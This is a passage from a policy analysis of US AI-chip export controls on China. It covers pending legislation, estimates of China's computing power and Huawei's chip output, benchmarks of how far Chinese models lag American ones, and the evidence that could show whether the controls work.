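The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, could give BIS a firmer legal basis for restricting remote use of chips. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access in the same way as exports. BIS could then restrict a Chinese company's use of chips in US data centres, which the November rule can't reach.

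That bill would only allow BIS to act, while McGuire describes a requirement to act. The effect of a requirement would depend on its details. A licence requirement with no minimum size could cover a Chinese student renting one chip for an afternoon. If it copied the November threshold, a lab could still avoid it by splitting its work among smaller sites. Congress could also require licences but leave BIS free to grant nearly all of them.

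### Would a law hold?

Even if Congress made tighter chip controls law, a president might not enforce them. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the deadline. If he did something similar with chips, Congress might find it hard to get a court to intervene. A statute would still make it riskier for a company to ship Blackwells to China, because a later administration could prosecute it for breaking the law.

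Statutes are also slow to change, a drawback when chips improve every year. Mast's June text would have barred BIS from changing the performance limits until two years after the AI strategy reached Congress. After that, BIS would have needed a majority vote of an interagency committee. Commerce normally has the final say on that committee unless another department appeals, so requiring a vote would have reduced the influence of Lutnick and his successors.

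Beijing objects to all three bills. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said in July that they would cause "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could respond by restricting rare earths again, and the truce that suspended its widest mineral controls expires on 10 January 2027. Trump would then have less to offer China for lifting new restrictions, because he could not lawfully waive a ban that Congress had written. Over time this might discourage China from retaliating, since it would gain less, but in the next few months it could make a shortage harder to end.

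The White House has been inconsistent on tighter controls. It helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January. But the administration has itself since restricted remote access, and Trump reportedly backed tighter curbs on Nvidia before it did so.

The three bills have already got further than the GAIN AI Act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, approved them in early December, as the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed was building bipartisan support. On 8 December Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, released the final text as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

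The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text, though the House could do so within days. Trump could veto the whole bill to stop the chip measures. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 for other reasons, and Congress overrode him.

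## Have the controls slowed China, or helped it build its own industry?

The bills before Congress are based on the assumption that withholding chips and machines slows China down. Critics think it mostly leads China to learn to do without American technology. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "slowing China" can mean that the country has less computing power, its AI models are further behind, or its chip industry is weaker. The controls could have achieved one without the others. The evidence that China has less computing power is strong, while the evidence on models and the chip industry is much more mixed.

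### Does China have less computing power?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the AI chips Chinese companies can use, grouped by how the companies got them. It converts each chip into H100 equivalents based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The count leaves out the H200s that Trump later allowed.

| How Chinese companies got the chips | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range |
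|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion estimate, inferred from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, reached nearly the same total. The two researchers compared results only after they had finished, which makes the agreement somewhat reassuring, though with ranges this wide it could be luck. The figure for renting is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds for similar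 reasons.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is small by any available measure. ChinaTalk's total for China equals about 14% of what the leading chip designers had sold. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a falling share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in 2025, about 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

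A small share doesn't prove that the controls caused it, since Chinese AI companies also have less money. Epoch AI finds that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI between them. But Chinese buyers provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If China still got the same share, this year's deliveries alone would come to

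0.21 × 23 million ≈ 4.8 million H100 equivalents

That is well above ChinaTalk's median for China's total from all sources. The comparison is rough, because the 21% included gaming chips and Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill. But even a third of that amount would have increased China's total by more than half. There was also demand, since companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China in the six months to May 2026. Electricity doesn't seem to be the constraint either. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the US since 2010 and that chips are the bottleneck.

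Chinese developers mostly agree. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang Wenfeng telling investors in July 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", based on meeting minutes that the business news service Yicai saw. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, more cautiously call the viral remarks "widely attributed" to Liang. Liang was raising money, so he had an obvious reason to say that DeepSeek lacked only resources, but he had little reason to make American policy look good in a private meeting.

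### How much did the gaps let through?

ChinaTalk's breakdown also allows a rough test of the complaint that loopholes and delay blunted the controls. Of the 460,000 H100 equivalents that China bought legally, only about 63,000 were A100s and similar chips sold before October 2022. The other 400,000 were chips that Nvidia and AMD sold within the later limits, such as the A800, the H800 and the H20. Adding the smuggled and rented chips gives

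400,000 + 452,000 + 1,026,000 ≈ 1.9 million

About two-thirds of China's computing power came through routes that the rules left open or that enforcement failed to close. Without those routes, China would have had about a million H100 equivalents. Closing every gap would have cut that total by less than this suggests, because buyers who lost one route would have tried harder with the others. On the other hand, ChinaTalk's unit ignores memory bandwidth, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100s.

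Most of the restriction that officials announced never took effect. This weakens both the argument that the controls have failed and therefore can't work, and the claim by some of those officials that the controls have worked.

### What limits Huawei?

Chinese-made chips now account for about half of the computing power located inside China, by ChinaTalk's count, and Huawei made over three-quarters of that half. Huawei's output therefore matters a great deal to both sides. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider:

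880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Epoch's 2026 estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign-made memory before BIS restricted exports of it in December 2024. Epoch thinks the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026.

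The processors themselves were partly foreign too. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had built up more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about 1.45 million chips. SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's total shipments for 2024 and 2025 at 1.3 million, so in principle the TSMC dies could have supplied all of them.

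SMIC has since taken over more of this work, and the change shows in the chips. Epoch puts the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The 910C, Huawei's best chip of the year before, scores about 12,000. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the 950's dies because SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The new chip is better in other respects. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy as the 910C to generate a token.

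SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC is also slower, taking around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

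Yet memory seems to be a tighter limit than SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced production at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculates that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That estimate already assumes CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which Huawei could keep making.

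Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. This would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but at least four times everything China has now. Huawei's share of the total matters more if the controls are meant to keep the US ahead, but the absolute amount matters more if they are meant to keep China from reaching a particular military or cyber capability. In that case, the controls would mostly have delayed China.

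Some supporters of the controls make Huawei look weaker than it is. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. By Epoch's figures, a hundredfold increase on Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, close to what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. CFR argues more convincingly that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

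### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index of AI ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

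The US government's own testers find a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. CAISI uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and fits both so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

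CAISI learns more about the frontier from a hard question that only strong models answer correctly than from an easy one that every model gets right. On its published scale, each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

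According to CAISI, the same model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. But DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, which is quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Model or group | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | General index | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | 2 months |
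| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese open-weight models | Mozilla's comparison | 4 months |

The last two rows come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Much of the spread comes from what each test measures. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for questions they have never seen.

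Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 divided opinion for the same reason. It beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a coding comparison, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. A week after the model's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the leading American models in hacking. Those models took complete control of the target in 20 of 41 software attacks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

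The lag has probably shortened. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a trend over several years is hard to measure because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out. A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If American companies are improving faster than before, a model three months behind today is further behind than a model three months behind was in 2024.

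### Why isn't the lag longer?

If China has a seventh of the computing power or less, one might expect its models to be years behind. One reason they are not is that the final training run of a strong model takes less computing power than people often assume. Cunningham examined LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. A standard approximation allows six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens:

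6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Kimi K3 probably needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, if Moonshot used a similar amount of text. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could complete this training run in about 49 days, and the same number of Nvidia's GB300s in about five days. A Chinese lab has enough chips for one such run but may struggle to find enough for the rest of the project, because the final run may use a fifth or less of the total computing power and experiments use most of the remainder. A chip shortage would therefore show up first as fewer experiments, slower releases and worse service for customers, which benchmarks don't measure directly.

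Another reason is distillation, which Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports could undercut the chip controls. A lab that trains on the outputs of American models will tend to trail them by a few months however many chips it has. Its models would also do better on familiar kinds of question than on unusual ones. The results for both DeepSeek and Kimi fit that pattern, though preparing for public tests would also produce it.

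The best Chinese labs could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy, so their models are weak evidence of what would happen under a control that worked.

Chips are clearly not the only thing that matters. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, and it also designs its own. But its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

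### Why both sides cite DeepSeek

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 of the H800s that Nvidia sold in China under the 2022 rule. ITIF, the think tank that opposed Biden's worldwide caps, cites DeepSeek's success as evidence that China doesn't need the best chips. People who want tighter controls reply that the H800 was barely weaker than the H100, so DeepSeek shows what China can do with good chips.

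Both readings fit the facts, because neither side knows what DeepSeek would have built with ten times as many H800s or with none. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in China, so V3 used fewer than 2% of them. A model reflects the rules in force when its developer bought the chips. V3 came out at the end of 2024, but it was mainly a test of the 2022 rule, which BIS had already replaced.

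LongCat raises the same problem. Cunningham estimates that it took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak would have needed

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

Critics of the controls can point to Meituan, which trained a very large model without Nvidia chips, but supporters can reply that it needed about six times as many chips to produce a model well below the frontier. The chips also may not have been wholly Chinese. Meituan's description suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar, from a generation that depended on foreign memory.

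DeepSeek's experience with Huawei is also mixed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. By July 2026 DeepSeek reportedly had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running a finished model but puts the ratio for training at eight or ten to one. He concludes that the controls raise Chinese developers' costs and influence how they design models more than they determine whether the models get built. That seems right for a model of LongCat's size, but it is less certain for training runs as large as the biggest American ones, because a country with few chips can't easily use eight for every one its rival uses.

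### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

ITIF mainly argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market that Nvidia would otherwise have kept. When BIS restricted the H20, ITIF put Nvidia's loss at $5.5 billion, though Nvidia eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion. In a later article, ITIF adds that American sales deny Chinese companies the scale they need to compete abroad. Huang has encouraged this view, saying that China is "right behind us".

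Huawei has gained customers. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware, which also quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had "dropped to zero" in China. That can't be true of all of 2026, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips there in the quarter to October. Other Chinese companies are growing too. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports a target more than three times as high. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, which gives CXMT guaranteed demand that helps it expand.

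Some of this would have happened anyway. ITIF's own figures show that the Chinese government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before any countrywide chip control. The 2024 fund was larger, at 344 billion. The second fund was 47% bigger than the first, and if the third had grown at the same rate it would have been

204 × 1.47 ≈ 300 billion yuan

That leaves about 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion, that the controls of 2022 and 2023 could explain. Two funds are too few to establish a trend, and the 2019 fund may itself have been partly a response to American pressure, since it came after the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing. But China was clearly spending heavily on self-sufficiency before Biden restricted any chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly notes that Chinese companies were working on chip design years before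 the AI boom.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose to 14% in 2023, but this rise is equally hard to interpret. The figures start in 2020, almost two years before the October 2022 rule, and Chinese factories largely kept their access to foreign equipment over that period.

Controls on finished chips, as distinct from controls on the means of making them, give Chinese developers a reason to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, find the faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could plausibly make CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software, competitive. Huawei has also made progress in connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and Huawei plans to ship a system with 8,192.

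Controls on equipment and memory, by contrast, limit how many chips Huawei can make, whatever the demand, so it gains less from a protected market. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at 5-nanometre-class technology or worse until at least 2030 because it lacks advanced lithography machines. Epoch also expects Nvidia's lead per chip, measured on 4-bit arithmetic, to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year.

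The chip controls have probably improved Chinese software and system design faster than open trade would have, while the equipment controls have held back manufacturing. ITIF largely agrees about the equipment controls. It praises Biden for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict lithography machines, because it thinks equipment is easier to control than chips. It disagrees with supporters of the controls mainly about chips. It would let Chinese companies that aren't on a restricted list buy each new model after a six- or twelve-month wait. Under a twelve-month wait, they could have ordered Nvidia's B200 from late 2025, whereas Huawei doesn't expect to ship anything comparable until late 2028.

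### What evidence would settle it?

No country resembles China closely enough to show what would have happened without the controls. Stockpiles also delay and disguise the controls' effects. Stockpiled foreign memory and TSMC dies made Huawei's output look like a domestic success in 2024 and 2025, and postponed much of the effect of the December 2024 memory rule by about two years.

The end of the stockpile should make evidence from 2027 more informative. If Huawei's output stalls or falls, the memory control is working and the earlier growth depended heavily on foreign parts. If CXMT instead increases production faster than Epoch assumes, ITIF's argument will look much stronger. It would also gain support if Huawei began selling large numbers of AI chips abroad, or if Chinese labs chose Huawei for their most important training runs when they could freely get Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why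 China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that the labs will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. Beijing's limits on H200 imports make their preferences harder to observe, since a company that buys Huawei's chips may have had no choice.

Cutting off the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas would test more quickly whether chips are decisive. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If data centres cut off Chinese tenants in February 2027 and Moonshot keeps to its old schedule, that would be evidence against the view that chips are decisive.

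A delay would be harder to interpret, because American developers are blocking distillation at the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, to both measures. The renting rule was only a week old, and existing tenants could keep their chips until February, so it had probably done little yet. Comparing companies might separate the two causes. Meituan says it trains on Chinese chips in China, so losing access to foreign data centres should hurt it much less than it hurts Moonshot. If Moonshot falls behind Meituan next year, the lost chips are the likelier cause, but if both slow down, the block on distillation may have mattered more.
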